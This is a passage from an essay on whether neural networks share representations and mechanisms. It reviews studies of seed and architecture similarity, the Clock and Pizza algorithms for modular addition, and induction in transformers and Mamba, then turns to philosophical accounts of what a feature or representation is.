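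Shi and colleagues measured how much each input's ten nearest neighbours overlap between two models, and how that overlap changed as the number of images rose from 256 to 16,384. Pairs of Pythia models that differed only in seed kept nearly all of their overlap, pairs of vision models kept roughly two fifths, and pairs of one vision and one language model kept less than a tenth. By this measure, the models look like a heterogeneous family. However, the vision models were given photographs and the language models were given captions, so some of the drop in the mixed pairs must come from the inputs. The figures also don't show what happens to the overlap as models improve.

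Changing the objective can be enough to break the agreement. Shi and colleagues trained image networks with two objectives that both teach them to give similar vectors to two versions of the same picture. Learners with these objectives came to agree on the order of all distances in a simplified mathematical model, but all 64 pairs of actual networks failed even the nearest-neighbour test.

The same recipe doesn't always produce the same distances either. A linear autoencoder compresses its input with one linear map and reconstructs it with another. The second map can undo a distortion introduced by the first, so the task doesn't determine the distances in the compressed representation. When Shi and colleagues used plain gradient descent from ordinary starting weights, the distances didn't match in any pair of runs they compared, however much data they used. When they added a penalty on large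 weights, or started from very small weights, the distances matched reliably once there was enough data. Researchers who use agreement between seeds as a standard therefore have to measure it for each recipe.

A decisive experiment would give every network the same inputs, choose which layers to compare in advance, keep the number of neighbours proportional to the number of inputs, and correct for chance. It would also include untrained versions of each network and highly capable networks that aren't transformers. None of the studies above does all of this. If, as capability rose, the representations of networks with different recipes became as similar as those of networks with the same recipe, that would be strong evidence for a single kind. If a gap persisted between architectures or objectives, AI models would be a family in this respect, and researchers could divide it along those lines.

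## Do different networks use the same mechanisms?

Two networks can represent the same inputs as similar and still compute their outputs by different steps. Similarity scores can't detect this because they compare only activations, not the computation that produced them. To compare mechanisms, researchers have to find a circuit in each network and then decide whether the two circuits are the same.

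### What "the same circuit" could mean

Neuroscientists have a similar problem because no two brains have identical wiring, but they still sort neurons into types by what the cells do, when they are active and what they connect to. Trott modelled his five measures of sameness, which he calls axes of correspondence, on this practice. The table applies them to the induction head, which finds an earlier copy of the current token and promotes the token that followed that copy.

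| Axis | Two circuits match if they | Evidence from induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | do the same job | Heads that do this job appear in models of many sizes |
| Developmental | form at a similar point in training | They develop along similar lines as models train |
| Positional | sit in the same layer, or at a similar relative depth | They tend to sit at similar relative depths |
| Relational | connect to similar parts | They work with a previous-token head, by definition |
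| Configurational | occupy the same region of weight space or activation space | None that Trott mentions |

Trott thinks two circuits must match on the functional axis to count as doing the same thing, and that the other axes add detail. He suggests that induction heads recur because what they do is close to the training objective. Tracking earlier tokens is an obvious way to predict the next one, and tokens are the units the model works with. By the same reasoning, circuits that researchers define by a human concept, such as sarcasm, should vary more between networks.

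Circuits in different networks can match in one respect but not another. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026), a preprint, examined three language models with about a billion active parameters each, trained on different data with different code. In each model, a group of three or four induction heads was necessary for an artificial repetition task, so the circuits match in function. Removing random heads from the same layers did no harm in two of the models but considerable harm in the third, so the evidence for the third is weaker.

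The position of these heads depends more on the network's design. *Through the Bottleneck* (2026) studied a transformer whose heads all read from a shared, compressed summary of the text. All five of its induction heads were in layer 12, whereas earlier work on ordinary transformers had found them spread over several layers. The previous-token heads were in layers 1 to 5, so the two steps still came in the usual order. The paper hypothesizes that sharing a summary makes it efficient for induction heads to be in the same layer.

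### Individuals and populations

Trott argues that interpretability researchers usually examine a single model but want conclusions about models in general. A doctor, by comparison, might study one patient to treat her, but many patients to learn about a disease. Trott counts a model's initial parameters as part of its identity, so two training runs of the same model with different seeds produce different individuals.

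The models in a study may not be typical of the class researchers want to generalize about. Psychologists once drew conclusions about people in general from samples made up largely of Western English speakers. Interpretability researchers have a worse version of this problem, because companies and laboratories build models for their own commercial or scientific reasons. Even a study of every available model would not cover a representative sample of possible models.

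For his experiment with Pythia, Trott therefore chose the narrowest populations he could find, seeds of the same architecture. He examined each model at 16 checkpoints, which are saved copies from different points in training. He gave every copy sentences from ten English stories and measured how much attention each head paid to the token immediately before the current one:

R_h = [1 / (n − 1)] · Σ A_h(i, i − 1), summed from i = 2 to n

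Here n is the number of tokens in the sentence, and A_h(i, i − 1) is the share of head h's attention at token i that goes to the previous token. The sum starts at the second token because the first has nothing before it. If the shares in a four-token sentence are 0.9, 0.6 and 0.9, the head's score is 0.8.

These heads emerged after about 1,000 training steps in all the models. In the larger models they emerged slightly earlier, and attention to the previous token rose more steeply and peaked higher. The training curves had an average correlation of 0.99 between models of the same size trained from different seeds, and 0.95 between models of different sizes. But any two curves that start low, rise once and level off will correlate strongly, so the agreement in timing is more informative than these correlations.

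The heads' position was less predictable. In the smallest model, they formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Their position showed only limited agreement across model sizes, with some sign of a peak in the middle layers.

All the Pythia models learned from the same data, so the experiment can't show whether the timing would hold for a different training set. Trott also did not remove heads to test what they contribute, so a head could attend to the previous token but copy nothing useful from it.

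He answers several objections to the project. One is that interpretability might only be about individual models, so nobody needs to generalise. He agrees that generalisation would be unnecessary in that case, but points out that many researchers say they are looking for universal circuits. Another objection is that his case is too easy. He replies that he chose it for that reason, since generalisation that failed between seeds would be hopeless elsewhere. A third is that most developers don't release several seeds. He says this makes the problem harder to study but no less important, and that some open models do allow such study.

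The objection from automation is harder to answer. If software could quickly find the circuits in any new model, researchers could examine each one directly and would have less need to extrapolate. Trott replies that they would still need a theory to describe how the models differ, and that having such a theory is one sign of scientific progress. That is a good reason for scientists to want a theory, but a safety team that only wants to know what is inside its own model could reasonably ignore it. The team would need a theory if it wanted to predict what a model will contain before training it.

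### Adding numbers on a clock face

A small task that researchers understand completely allows a stricter test of whether networks use the same mechanism. One such task is modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as on a 12-hour clock, so 10 + 3 = 1.

One way to do this is to place the numbers around a circle, 30 degrees apart, and add their angles. Ten is at 300 degrees and three is at 90. Together they make 390, which is the same direction as 30 degrees, where the 1 is. A network can store each number as a point on a circle, with the cosine and sine of its angle as coordinates. To add two angles it then needs identities such as

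cos(a + b) = cos a · cos b − sin a · sin b

which involve multiplying one input's coordinates by the other's. An attention layer can do this multiplication. Nanda and colleagues had reported that a small transformer worked this way, and the method became known as the Clock.

Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) described a second method in *The Clock and the Pizza*. They trained transformers to add modulo 59, and in some they replaced the learned attention with constant attention, which gives both inputs equal weight whatever they are. These networks still learned the task. The researchers concluded that these networks averaged the two points instead of adding the angles.

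On a clock face, the midpoint between 12 and 1 is at 15 degrees, near the rim. The midpoint between 10 and 3 is also at 15 degrees, but close to the centre, and the midpoint between 5 and 8 is directly opposite, at 195 degrees. Each pair adds up to 1 on the clock, and all three midpoints are on the same line through the centre. Pairs that add up to 2 have their midpoints on a line 15 degrees further round. A network can therefore find the sum by computing which line is nearest to the midpoint, like finding which slice of a pizza it is in. This needs something like an absolute value, to treat the two ends of the line alike, and ordinary network layers compute that easily.

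The Pizza method can't distinguish between pairs of numbers on opposite sides of the clock, such as 1 and 7 or 2 and 8, because their midpoints are all at the centre even though their sums differ. With 59 numbers, no pair is exactly opposite, but some are close. The network compensates by using several circles that arrange the numbers in different orders. When Zhong and colleagues kept only one circle in a Pizza network, its accuracy was 32.8 per cent, compared with 91.4 per cent with three circles.

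The two methods also give different scores to a candidate answer c:

Clock: cos(w(a + b − c))

Pizza: |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b − c))

where w is the angle that one unit takes up on the circle. The extra factor in the Pizza formula shrinks as the two inputs approach opposite sides. Zhong and colleagues measured whether a network's score for the right answer depended on the gap between the inputs, on a scale where 0 means that it depends entirely on the gap and 1 that the gap is irrelevant. Their constant-attention network scored 0.17 and their ordinary transformer 0.85.

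They then varied the attention gradually from constant to fully learned. Networks switched fairly sharply from Pizza to Clock along the way, and wider networks switched when a larger part of the attention was learned. All these networks had the same training data and reached perfect accuracy, so a small change in design seemed enough to produce a different algorithm.

These were also the tidier cases. Only 34 per cent of the one-layer networks that solved the task arranged the numbers in clean circles, as did 6 to 12 per cent of those with two to four layers. Others used lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study.

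### One algorithm or two

Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the Geometry and Topology of Representations*, argue that the Clock and Pizza networks use the same algorithm after all. They grouped the first-layer neurons that respond to the same circle and looked at the shape that each group's activations form over all 3,481 pairs of inputs. Each neuron, they say, computes approximately

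cos(θₐ + φ) + cos(θ_b + ψ)

where θₐ and θ_b are the angles of the two inputs, and φ and ψ are shifts that the neuron learns. If φ and ψ are equal in every neuron, the group's activations form a flat disc, in which each pair of inputs is at the sum of its two points. This is the Pizza method's midpoint at twice the distance from the centre. If φ and ψ are unrelated, the activations form a torus, the surface of a doughnut, with one angle for each input. The circle that the Clock method requires can't arise under either condition.

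Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues tested this on one Clock network and one Pizza network that Zhong and colleagues had published. Both formed discs, with two dimensions accounting for more than 99 per cent of the variation in each. Across hundreds of newly trained networks, the patterns of shifts were very similar whether attention was constant or learned. A simpler network that received the two inputs side by side formed a torus instead. The researchers count both shapes as one class because adding the torus's coordinates in pairs gives the disc.

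The disc in the supposed Clock network is strong evidence against the original interpretation, because learned attention could have multiplied the inputs and apparently didn't. The claim that the networks belong to a single class is weaker. If a network stores each input on a circle, a pair of inputs already lies on a torus before any further computation. Any weighted sum of their coordinates is a projection of that torus, so the simpler networks could hardly have fallen outside the class. A hypothesis that allows every projection is also hard to refute, since one projection collapses the whole torus to a point.

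Zhong and colleagues' measurements also need explaining, because two networks that scored 0.17 and 0.85 on the same test must differ somewhere, even if their first layers form the same shape. The theorem about discs and tori assumes that neurons respond in simple waves, so it may not cover the many networks that didn't arrange the numbers in circles.

Whether these networks use the same mechanism therefore depends on the level of detail at which they are described. They all compute the same sums, but no two have the same weights. At an intermediate level, the attention networks all use a disc, and they belong to the same class as the torus network only if projections count as the same structure. The right level depends on what researchers want to predict. To predict which sums a network will get wrong when its activations are noisy, they should distinguish discs from tori, because a disc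 puts nearly opposite numbers close to its centre, where they are easy to confuse, and a torus doesn't. The broader class may be more useful for deciding how to look for structure in a new network.

### Matching features by rotation

Networks may also represent the same features in different directions. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (McCann, 2026), a single-author preprint, claims that networks differing only in their random seed compute the same function in coordinates rotated relative to one another. Similarity scores such as CKA ignore rotations, so networks could score highly and still differ in this way.

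McCann used sparse autoencoders, in which an encoder determines which features are present in an activation and a decoder holds one direction for each feature. Researchers usually compare features across networks by comparing decoders. In nine versions of the 70-million-parameter Pythia model, trained from different random seeds, at least 99 per cent of the features at intermediate layers had a reasonably close counterpart in another seed. But an autoencoder trained on one seed reconstructed another seed's activations very poorly, and from the middle layers on it did worse than guessing the average activation every time. After McCann fitted a single rotation for each pair of networks, using one batch of activations, the same autoencoder accounted for 85 to 99 per cent of the variation.

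This is weaker evidence of shared features than it seems. In a smaller model, McCann also gave an autoencoder random noise with the same mean and covariance as the real activations, and it accounted for 94 to 98 per cent of the variation in the noise. Good reconstruction may therefore require little more than the right mean and covariance. A better test is whether the same features are active on the same tokens. In Pythia, rotation raised the average correlation from almost zero to between 0.25 and 0.44, depending on the layer. The rotation recovers part of what the networks share but leaves much of the difference between them.

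The matching decoders are also puzzling because McCann reports that the rotations are statistically indistinguishable from random ones. In 512 dimensions, a random rotation leaves almost every direction nearly perpendicular to where it started, so the decoders of two seeds should hardly match until someone undoes the rotation. Perhaps the autoencoders started with the same random weights and changed little during training. The match would then come from how McCann trained the autoencoders, not from the networks.

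McCann predicts that tools that work on activations will transfer between networks better than tools that work on weights, once researchers have corrected for the rotation. The first group includes probes, sparse autoencoders and steering vectors, which are directions that researchers add to a network's activations to change its behaviour. The second includes removing components to see what they do. In the smaller model, each component's importance in one network correlated only moderately (0.52 to 0.69) with its importance in another, even after McCann had aligned the weights as well as possible.

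The main evidence on steering vectors is that, without the correction, Pythia vectors from one seed disturbed the outputs of other seeds 1.8 to 10 times as much as those of their own. This fits the prediction, but a more important test is whether rotated vectors produce the intended effect. The comparisons are also limited to models with at most 70 million parameters and to pairs with the same architecture. If the prediction holds for larger models, researchers could translate a list of features from one seed to another with little effort, but they would still have to search each network for its circuits.

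### Transformers and state-space models

Changing the architecture is a more demanding test than changing the seed. A transformer can access every earlier token, whereas a state-space model (Mamba is the best known) processes the text in order and compresses it into a fixed-size state. *Comparing Latent Concept Formation in State Space Models and Transformers* (2026) notes that mechanistic research is still mostly about transformers.

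The most informative comparison is by Arora, Rathi and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic evaluation of Transformers and state space models*. They trained small models of several designs on associative recall. In this task, a model reads a list of key-value pairs, such as "A 2 C 3 F 9 D 1", then one of the keys, "C", and has to produce its value, "3". The lists had 32 pairs.

A transformer can solve this with the two steps of the induction circuit. The first layer records at "3" that "C" came before it, and the second layer uses this record to find "3" when "C" appears again. To test whether other designs do the same, Arora and colleagues changed the key in the list, which made the question unanswerable, and then restored the original activation at a single position just before the second layer. If the model answers correctly after the activation at the value is restored, the first layer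 must have stored the association there. If it answers correctly after the activation at the final key is restored, the first layer had already retrieved the information needed to answer. The table gives the probability of the correct answer, in per cent, for the four most successful designs at their largest size.

| Design | Original list | Key changed | Restored at the value | Restored at the final key |
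|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | 100.0 | 4.8 | 100.0 | 4.3 |
| Based | 98.5 | 7.4 | 98.5 | 7.1 |
| Mamba | 90.3 | 4.9 | 5.4 | 90.3 |
| DeltaNet | 84.8 | 1.3 | 0.5 | 84.7 |

The Based architecture alternates short convolutions, which mix each token with the few before it, with a form of attention that needs less compute. It behaved like the transformer. Mamba and DeltaNet instead appeared to complete the whole task in one layer. Taken alone, these results suggest that there are two mechanisms and that accuracy is a poor guide to which one a model uses.

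But Mamba also has a short convolution inside each layer, and it failed the task completely without one. By intervening inside the layers, Arora and colleagues found that the convolution moved information about the key forward. In nine of the ten working models it moved the information to the next key in the list, and in only one to the value. The rest of the layer then did the retrieval. They conclude that Mamba performs induction, since it first associates and then retrieves, although it does both in one layer and usually stores the association in an odd place. On Trott's axes, Mamba and the transformer match in function but differ in position, and they use different components.

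Studies of other models mostly agree with this. Wang, Ge and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Universality*, compared transformer and Mamba language models and found induction circuits with analogous structures, except that Mamba, unlike transformers, writes information about a token into its state one position late. *A Comparative Analysis of Attention versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning* (2026) found that Mamba-2 uses its convolution to bring separated tokens together and its state to keep track of what it has inferred, while in a transformer both depend on how far back attention can reach. *Understanding the Skill Gap in Recurrent Language Models* (2025) found that some transformer heads condense each segment of a text into one token and later heads collect these summaries. The later heads sometimes attend to irrelevant tokens, and this weakness is more pronounced in state-space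 models.

Studies agree less about features. Wang and colleagues found that most features are similar in the two architectures, but *Interpreting and Steering State-Space Models via Activation Subspace Bottlenecks* (2026) reports that only 5 per cent transfer between them. These findings may be compatible, because a feature in one network can resemble a feature in another without working in its place.

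A shared representation doesn't guarantee a shared mechanism either. *The Bayesian Geometry of Transformer Attention* (2025) tested whether networks could infer a hidden state from a series of observations. A transformer and a Mamba model both did this accurately, and their activations formed the same arrangement of clusters. The transformer produced this arrangement by comparing tokens through attention, while Mamba used each input to control how its internal state changed. The resemblance is weaker on ordinary web text, where *Global Divergence, Local Convergence* (2026) found that Mamba models spread their activations over more dimensions than transformers do.

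Arora and colleagues' second task helps explain these differences. They generated sequences with a branching structure, like that of a sentence, so that a key and its value could be several tokens apart. A short convolution is less suited to this because it reaches back only a few tokens. Each design mostly kept the mechanism it had used before. When the researchers removed Mamba's convolutions, it still learned the task, scoring 93.4 per cent, but it now stored the association at the value and retrieved it in the next layer, as a transformer does.

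So Mamba can learn either version of induction, depending on its components and its data. The experiments used small models and artificial tasks, so the result may not hold for large language models. For tasks like these, though, whether a network is a transformer or a state-space model is a poor guide to how it performs induction. A researcher would predict more from whether the network has a component that can move information from a key to a later token, and from how far apart the two usually are in its data.

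## Is representation one thing for interpretability to study?

Researchers have to decide what counts as a representation before they can sort representations into types, and the field has no agreed answer. Those who compare networks with scores such as CKA treat any activation vector as a representation. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) defines the term more narrowly, as a component inside a system whose function is to encode information about something outside it, and so to drive appropriate behaviour. Usama and Chang's untrained transformers had very similar representations in the broad sense. They seem to have had none in the narrow sense, because nothing had yet given their internal states a function.

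### Three definitions of a feature

The term "feature" is no clearer. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions: any function of the input, any property of the input that people can understand, or any property that a sufficiently large network would reliably dedicate a neuron to.

Olah and colleagues earlier described a neuron in an image classifier that responds to cat faces, furry legs and the fronts of cars. Suppose it also responds to a pattern of reflections that helps separate cars from vans but people have no concept for. The definitions differ on which of these properties are features.

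| Property of the image | Any function of the input | Something people understand | Gets a neuron in a large enough network |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contains the front of a car | yes | yes | probably |
| Contains any of the things this neuron responds to | yes | only as a list | probably not |
| Contains the unnamed pattern of reflections | yes | no | yes, if it is useful enough |

Elhage and colleagues thought the first definition was too broad, because "cat" and "car" look like features while "cat plus car" looks like a mixture of two. The second definition is too narrow, because if AlphaFold, a system that predicts how proteins fold, relied on a chemical structure that chemists had never noticed, that structure should still count. They wrote their paper with the third definition in mind, although they admitted it is slightly circular and warned against settling on a definition too early.

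The third definition has another drawback for anyone asking whether networks are alike. It counts a property as a feature only if large networks *reliably* give it a neuron, so features are to some extent universal by definition. If every large network divided up its inputs differently, there would be hardly any features under this definition, however orderly each network was inside.

It also depends on individual neurons mattering more than other directions, which is true only in some parts of a network. A researcher could rotate all of a language model's word vectors, undo the rotation in the next set of weights, and get a model that behaves identically, so no single coordinate of those vectors matters more than any other direction. The same is true of a transformer's residual stream, the running vector that every layer reads from and adds to, where researchers often look for features.

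### Features in the network and features in the world

People also use "feature" both for parts of a network and for properties of its input. The forum post *What the hell is a representation, anyway?* collects examples from well-known papers. Olah and colleagues write that weights connect features, which implies that features are inside the network, but also that neurons recognise "dog related features, including heads", which are in the picture. Elhage and colleagues mostly use the word for properties of the input, but they also call curve detectors, which are part of the network, a feature.

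Philosophers distinguish a representation's vehicle from its content. The vehicle is whatever inside the system does the representing, such as a neuron or a direction in activation space. The content is what the vehicle represents, such as a curve or a dog's head. On a map, the lines are vehicles and the roads are their content.

Saying that two networks "share features" could therefore mean that both represent curves, or that both represent them with the same kind of internal part. McCann's rotated networks might share contents while using different directions as vehicles. One catalogue of contents could then cover all of them, but the directions would have to be catalogued separately for each seed.

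### What fixes content

Finding a vehicle doesn't tell a researcher what it represents. In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren start from what the philosopher Jerry Fodor called the disjunction problem. Suppose a state in a woman's brain becomes active whenever she sees a dog. The dog causes the state, but so do the light reflected from the dog and the image on her retina, and on a dark evening a horse might cause it too. If a state represented whatever caused it, this one would represent "dog, or horse in bad light", and she could never mistake a horse for a dog.

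Proponents of teleosemantic theories reply that content depends on function. The state's evolved function is to guide how its owner deals with dogs, so it is in error when a horse activates it. In Donald Davidson's "Swampman" thought experiment, a well-known challenge to this reply, lightning strikes a swamp and happens to produce an exact copy of a man. The copy has no evolutionary history, so on the classical theory its internal states represent nothing, even though they work just as the man's do.

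Because neural networks, like Swampman, didn't evolve, Landau and Keren favour Nicholas Shea's version, in which learning from feedback can also give a state its function. On this view, Swampman begins without settled content and acquires it as he learns. According to *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models*, Mollo and Millière similarly argue that training a language model is a form of selection that gives its internal states functions, so those states can be wrong.

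Suppose a network's random starting weights happened to equal those of a fully trained network. A researcher would find the same circuits in both, but on any theory of representation that requires a history, only the trained network would contain representations. Such a network will never arise in practice, but the case shows that a taxonomy of representations in the philosophical sense would classify histories as well as internal parts.

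Function also depends on what the rest of the system does with a state, which is why similarity between two networks doesn't establish that they represent the same thing. Suppose every test photograph of a dog shows grass, and no other test photograph does. Two networks each have a state that is active for exactly the dog photographs, so the states match perfectly. One network uses its state to label pictures "dog", and the other uses its state to classify pictures as taken outdoors. On Shea's account, the two states have different contents. Photographs of dogs on carpets might reveal the difference, but a researcher could always have overlooked some other property that goes along with dogs.

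Gröger and colleagues showed that large networks can get high similarity scores by chance. Landau and Keren suggest that this is a practical effect of the disjunction problem, but that conflates two problems. The disjunction problem would remain even if the scores were perfect and chance played no part in them.

To show that networks share representations in the stronger sense, Landau and Keren want researchers to identify the vehicles, explain how they contribute to success and failure at a task, and trace their causal role. They think mechanistic interpretability could do this. Harding has started some of this work in a 2023 paper, which Williams and colleagues cite, that turns philosophical criteria for content into advice on choosing probes and interventions. She argues, for example, that one established method can't distinguish the content a researcher has in mind from a confounding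 one.

This is a fair standard for the claim that networks are converging on the structure of reality, but many uses of interpretability need less. An engineer can move a spam detector from one network to another if the relevant activations correlate with spam in both, without having to settle what those activations represent.

### Do networks have parts that represent?

The discussion so far assumes that some part of the network carries the content. Duede (2023), in *The Representational Status of Deep Learning Models*, thinks we have no good reason, in general, to believe this. He accepts that deep networks represent their targets, but argues that they do so largely as wholes and that we shouldn't expect to break them into local pieces that each mean something.

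A simple model can represent something as a whole even if none of its parameters represents a particular part of it. If a meteorologist fits a polynomial with ten coefficients to a year of daily temperatures, the curve represents the year fairly well. But no coefficient represents March, because changing any one of them moves the curve on almost every day.

Some philosophers draw a more drastic conclusion, that the networks scientists use to model something else cannot represent their targets at all. *Deep Neural Networks and Scientific Representation* (2026) sets out the argument, which is that parts of a network's structure, such as its weights, may be meaningless. Sullivan replies in *Do ML models represent their targets?* that such networks work like highly idealised toy models, which can teach scientists something without being similar to their targets. The polynomial also suggests that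 the sceptics go too far, since it represents temperatures well enough even though its individual coefficients mean nothing.

If Duede is right, a catalogue of one network's features may not apply to another network, even when the two behave alike. They could represent the same target equally well and have no matching parts, just as two formulas of different kinds can trace nearly the same curve. Each catalogue entry would be a researcher's summary of a pattern in one network, and there would be little reason to look for that pattern in another. Methods that treat the network as a single function from inputs to outputs would be unaffected.

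Duede's conclusion doesn't follow just from the fact that networks spread information over many neurons. Elhage and colleagues trained a small network to store five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were usually present, the network kept only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80 per cent of the time, it kept four, as two pairs of opposite directions. At 90 per cent it kept all five, arranged as a pentagon. This is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has dimensions. The directions interfere with one another slightly, but this does little harm because the features rarely occur together. Although the five features share two dimensions, each has its own direction, which a researcher could find and change. The experiment therefore shows that distributed coding is compatible with local features, but because Elhage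 and colleagues built the separate features into the data, it doesn't show whether large networks have them.

Interventions on large language models are better evidence. Templeton and colleagues (2024) found a direction in Claude 3 Sonnet that was active for the Golden Gate Bridge in several languages and in images. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* explains that this activity alone doesn't make the direction a representation of the bridge, because it could stand for bridges or famous landmarks in general, or be a by-product that the model never uses. However, the direction's strongest activations occurred only for this bridge, and when Templeton and colleagues held its activation at ten times the usual maximum, the model described itself as the Golden Gate Bridge.

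A July 2026 paper by Gurnee and colleagues, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, runs the same kind of test on many concepts. It introduces the Jacobian lens, which estimates how a small change to the residual stream at one layer affects what the model will later say. For each layer ℓ, the researchers compute

J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

where h_ℓ,t is the residual stream at layer ℓ and position t, and h_final,t′ is the residual stream at the last layer, at the same position or a later one. They average over positions and over a thousand prompts. Combining the result with the matrix that turns the last layer into word scores gives one direction for every token in the vocabulary. Moving the activations along the direction for "soccer" makes the model more disposed, in an average context, to say "soccer" at some point.

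In one experiment, researchers asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to think of a sport and then name it. It was about to answer "Soccer". They swapped the strengths of the "soccer" and "rugby" directions in its activations, changed nothing else, and it answered "Rugby". Across fourteen categories, including countries and animals, such swaps put the new item among the model's five most likely answers in 88 per cent of trials. None of the new items had been in the top ten before the swaps.

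These directions are local and keep their role across contexts, which is good evidence against a purely global account of this model but weaker evidence that the whole model decomposes into such directions. The lens selects directions for their effect on words, so we would expect them to have some effect on the model's answers. A small number of these directions never accounted for more than 10 per cent of the variance in an activation, so Duede could still be right about much of the remainder.

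### When the coffee feature activates on coffins

A local feature can also represent something other than what its label describes. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) examined sparse-autoencoder features in Llama 3.1, an open language model with eight billion parameters. Another language model had labeled each feature with a short description based on the texts that activated it. Ronge and colleagues adopt a test under which a feature represents a concept if it is active when the concept occurs in the input and if changing the feature changes the concept's role in the output.

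A feature described as "mentions of coffee and related terms" matched its description well. It was active on coffee words in English, German and Japanese. Given the opening "My favorite drink is", the unmodified model wrote mostly about mojitos, but it wrote about coffee when the feature was amplified.

Others did badly:

- A feature described as "references to coffee" was also active on "coffin".
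- One for the word "Morocco" was active on "morsel" and "morals".
- One for exposure to hazards or influential experiences was active on a photographer's exposure settings.
- One for drinks, particularly wine and coffee, was active on "cup of poison" but not on "coffee" by itself.
- One for discussions of climate change was active on more than 96 per cent of all tokens.

Five features in the same layer had descriptions that mentioned coffee. Ronge and colleagues wrote a list of ten terms to suit each description and measured how strongly all five features responded to every list. Only two of the five lists got their strongest response from the feature they were written for.

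The coffin case is Fodor's disjunction problem in a real network, because the feature could represent either coffee or coffee-or-coffins. An intervention largely settles the question. When Ronge and colleagues suppressed the feature in a sentence about a funeral, the model wrote about a casket instead of a coffin. The feature seems to represent the letters "coff". It passes both parts of the test for that content, so it is a good local representation with the wrong label. This is less surprising given that the feature is in layer 29 of 32, since a representation near the output may often concern the next piece of text. For example, Gurnee and colleagues asked Sonnet 4.5 to concentrate on citrus fruits while copying a sentence that contained "crookedly". Partway through that word, the lens showed "orange" across a range of layers, then "edly", the rest of the word, in the last few. Closeness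 to the output can't explain the Morocco feature, which is in layer 18.

The climate feature is harder to defend, since a state that is active almost all the time can't distinguish climate change from other topics. It might be an artefact of the autoencoder. Ronge and colleagues present their cases as warnings rather than as a representative sample, so the cases don't show how common such failures are. They also had no access to Claude, and say they rely on weak universality to treat results from Llama as relevant to it. So even critics of feature catalogues need some view about which networks resemble each other.

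The overlapping coffee features also raise the worry that the autoencoder determines how many features there are. Templeton and colleagues found one San Francisco feature in an autoencoder with a million features, two in one with four million and eleven in one with 34 million. Researchers often treat this "feature splitting" as a sign that they haven't yet found the true set of features, but Williams and colleagues question whether a true set exists. Biologists study organs, cells and molecules without asking which is the correct division of an animal, and the most useful level depends on what they want to explain or control.

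That is a good answer to splitting itself, since eleven fine features and one coarse one can both be accurate, just as a street map and a road atlas can. It doesn't explain the five coffee features, because nobody has shown that they mark any distinctions within the concept of coffee.

### Several types in one model

Even a complete and correctly labelled list of features would leave out some of what a model has learned. Beckmann and Queloz's *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* distinguishes three levels of understanding and connects each to a different kind of internal organisation. At the lowest level, a model has a feature that unites many descriptions of the same thing, such as Michael Jordan. At the next, it connects features into facts, such as that Michael Jordan is a basketball player, and tracks changes in the world. At the highest, it learns a compact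 circuit that replaces many separately memorised facts with the principle behind them.

The highest level can appear suddenly. In grokking, a network seems for a long time to only memorise its training examples, then abruptly begins to solve new ones, usually while becoming simpler inside. The networks that learned to add on a clock face contain a circuit that captures a rule.

Only the lowest level fits the usual picture of a representation as a state that stands for something. While a model processes a recipe, the fact about Michael Jordan exists in its weights and probably nowhere in its activations. A circuit for addition follows a rule but needn't contain a state that stands for it. Williams and colleagues make a related point about contents, that a network might represent objects and properties, or whole propositions, such as that Paris is the capital of France. It might also, like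 a person, treat a proposition as true or as something to bring about. A list of directions labelled "Paris" and "capital" doesn't show which of these the network is doing.

Beckmann and Queloz add that the levels coexist. A single model may answer one question with a general circuit and another with a shallow statistical shortcut, so they advise against asking which level language models as a class belong to. This matters for a taxonomy of mechanisms because the mechanisms inside one model may differ more from each other than the mechanisms two models use for the same task.

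Gurnee and colleagues found that even the representation of a single concept can be divided into parts with different effects. They recorded Sonnet 4.5's activations just before it answered a request such as "Tell me about [concept]", subtracted the average for a hundred other concepts, and split the result in two. One part was the best approximation they could build from sixteen of the lens's word directions, and the other was the remainder. The word-like part typically made up 6 to 7 per cent of the variance. When they repeated the swapping experiment with only that part, the swap succeeded in 59 per cent of trials. With the remainder, scaled to the same strength, it succeeded in 5 per cent, and in none when they also prevented the concept from re-entering the word directions in later layers.

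Another of their experiments suggests that the model also uses the leftover part. They gave the model a passage whose next word had to be an adjective. When they asked for the next word, the model supplied an adjective, although the lens did not show "adjective" at any position in the passage. When they asked which part of speech came next, the lens showed "adjective" at three positions. The model used the grammatical information both times but made it available for report only when the question required it. Anthropic, which develops Claude, says in a companion post that when the word-like representations were suppressed, Claude still wrote fluently and recalled simple facts but lost its higher-order cognitive functions.

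So it is reasonable to conclude that one model needs at least two types of representation, those it can report and reason with flexibly and those it only uses. The exact border depends partly on the researchers' method, because they choose how many word directions to allow, usually up to 25, and the lens misses concepts that take more than one token to write. But the difference between 59 and 5 per cent is a fact about the model. In feature splitting, by contrast, the number of types changes with the size of the autoencoder while the model stays the same. There is better reason to attribute a type to the network if interventions on its members have effects that interventions on other states don't.

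### If "representation" is several notions

Those who think AI models are one kind would have to defend that view separately for each notion of representation, because agreement between models in one sense is little evidence of agreement in another. Similarity scores compare activations, and the untrained transformers show that activations can be very alike even when no state has a function. A claim that different networks share content requires comparing what they use their matching states for, and very few studies have done this. The case for a single kind also looks weaker for some notions than for others. Only models that produce words can have representations they can put into words, so that notion could at most unite language models.

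This is easier to explain on the family view, since the notions pick out different, overlapping classes. An untrained network has representations in the loose sense but not in the functional one. A decision tree may have them only in the functional sense, because it has no activations, but its split on distance from the city centre arguably has the function of carrying information about a flat. Family theorists still need to explain why several properties should go together in the networks that have them. Training is a plausible explanation, because it could make a state track something, give it a use and keep it stable, all for the same reason.

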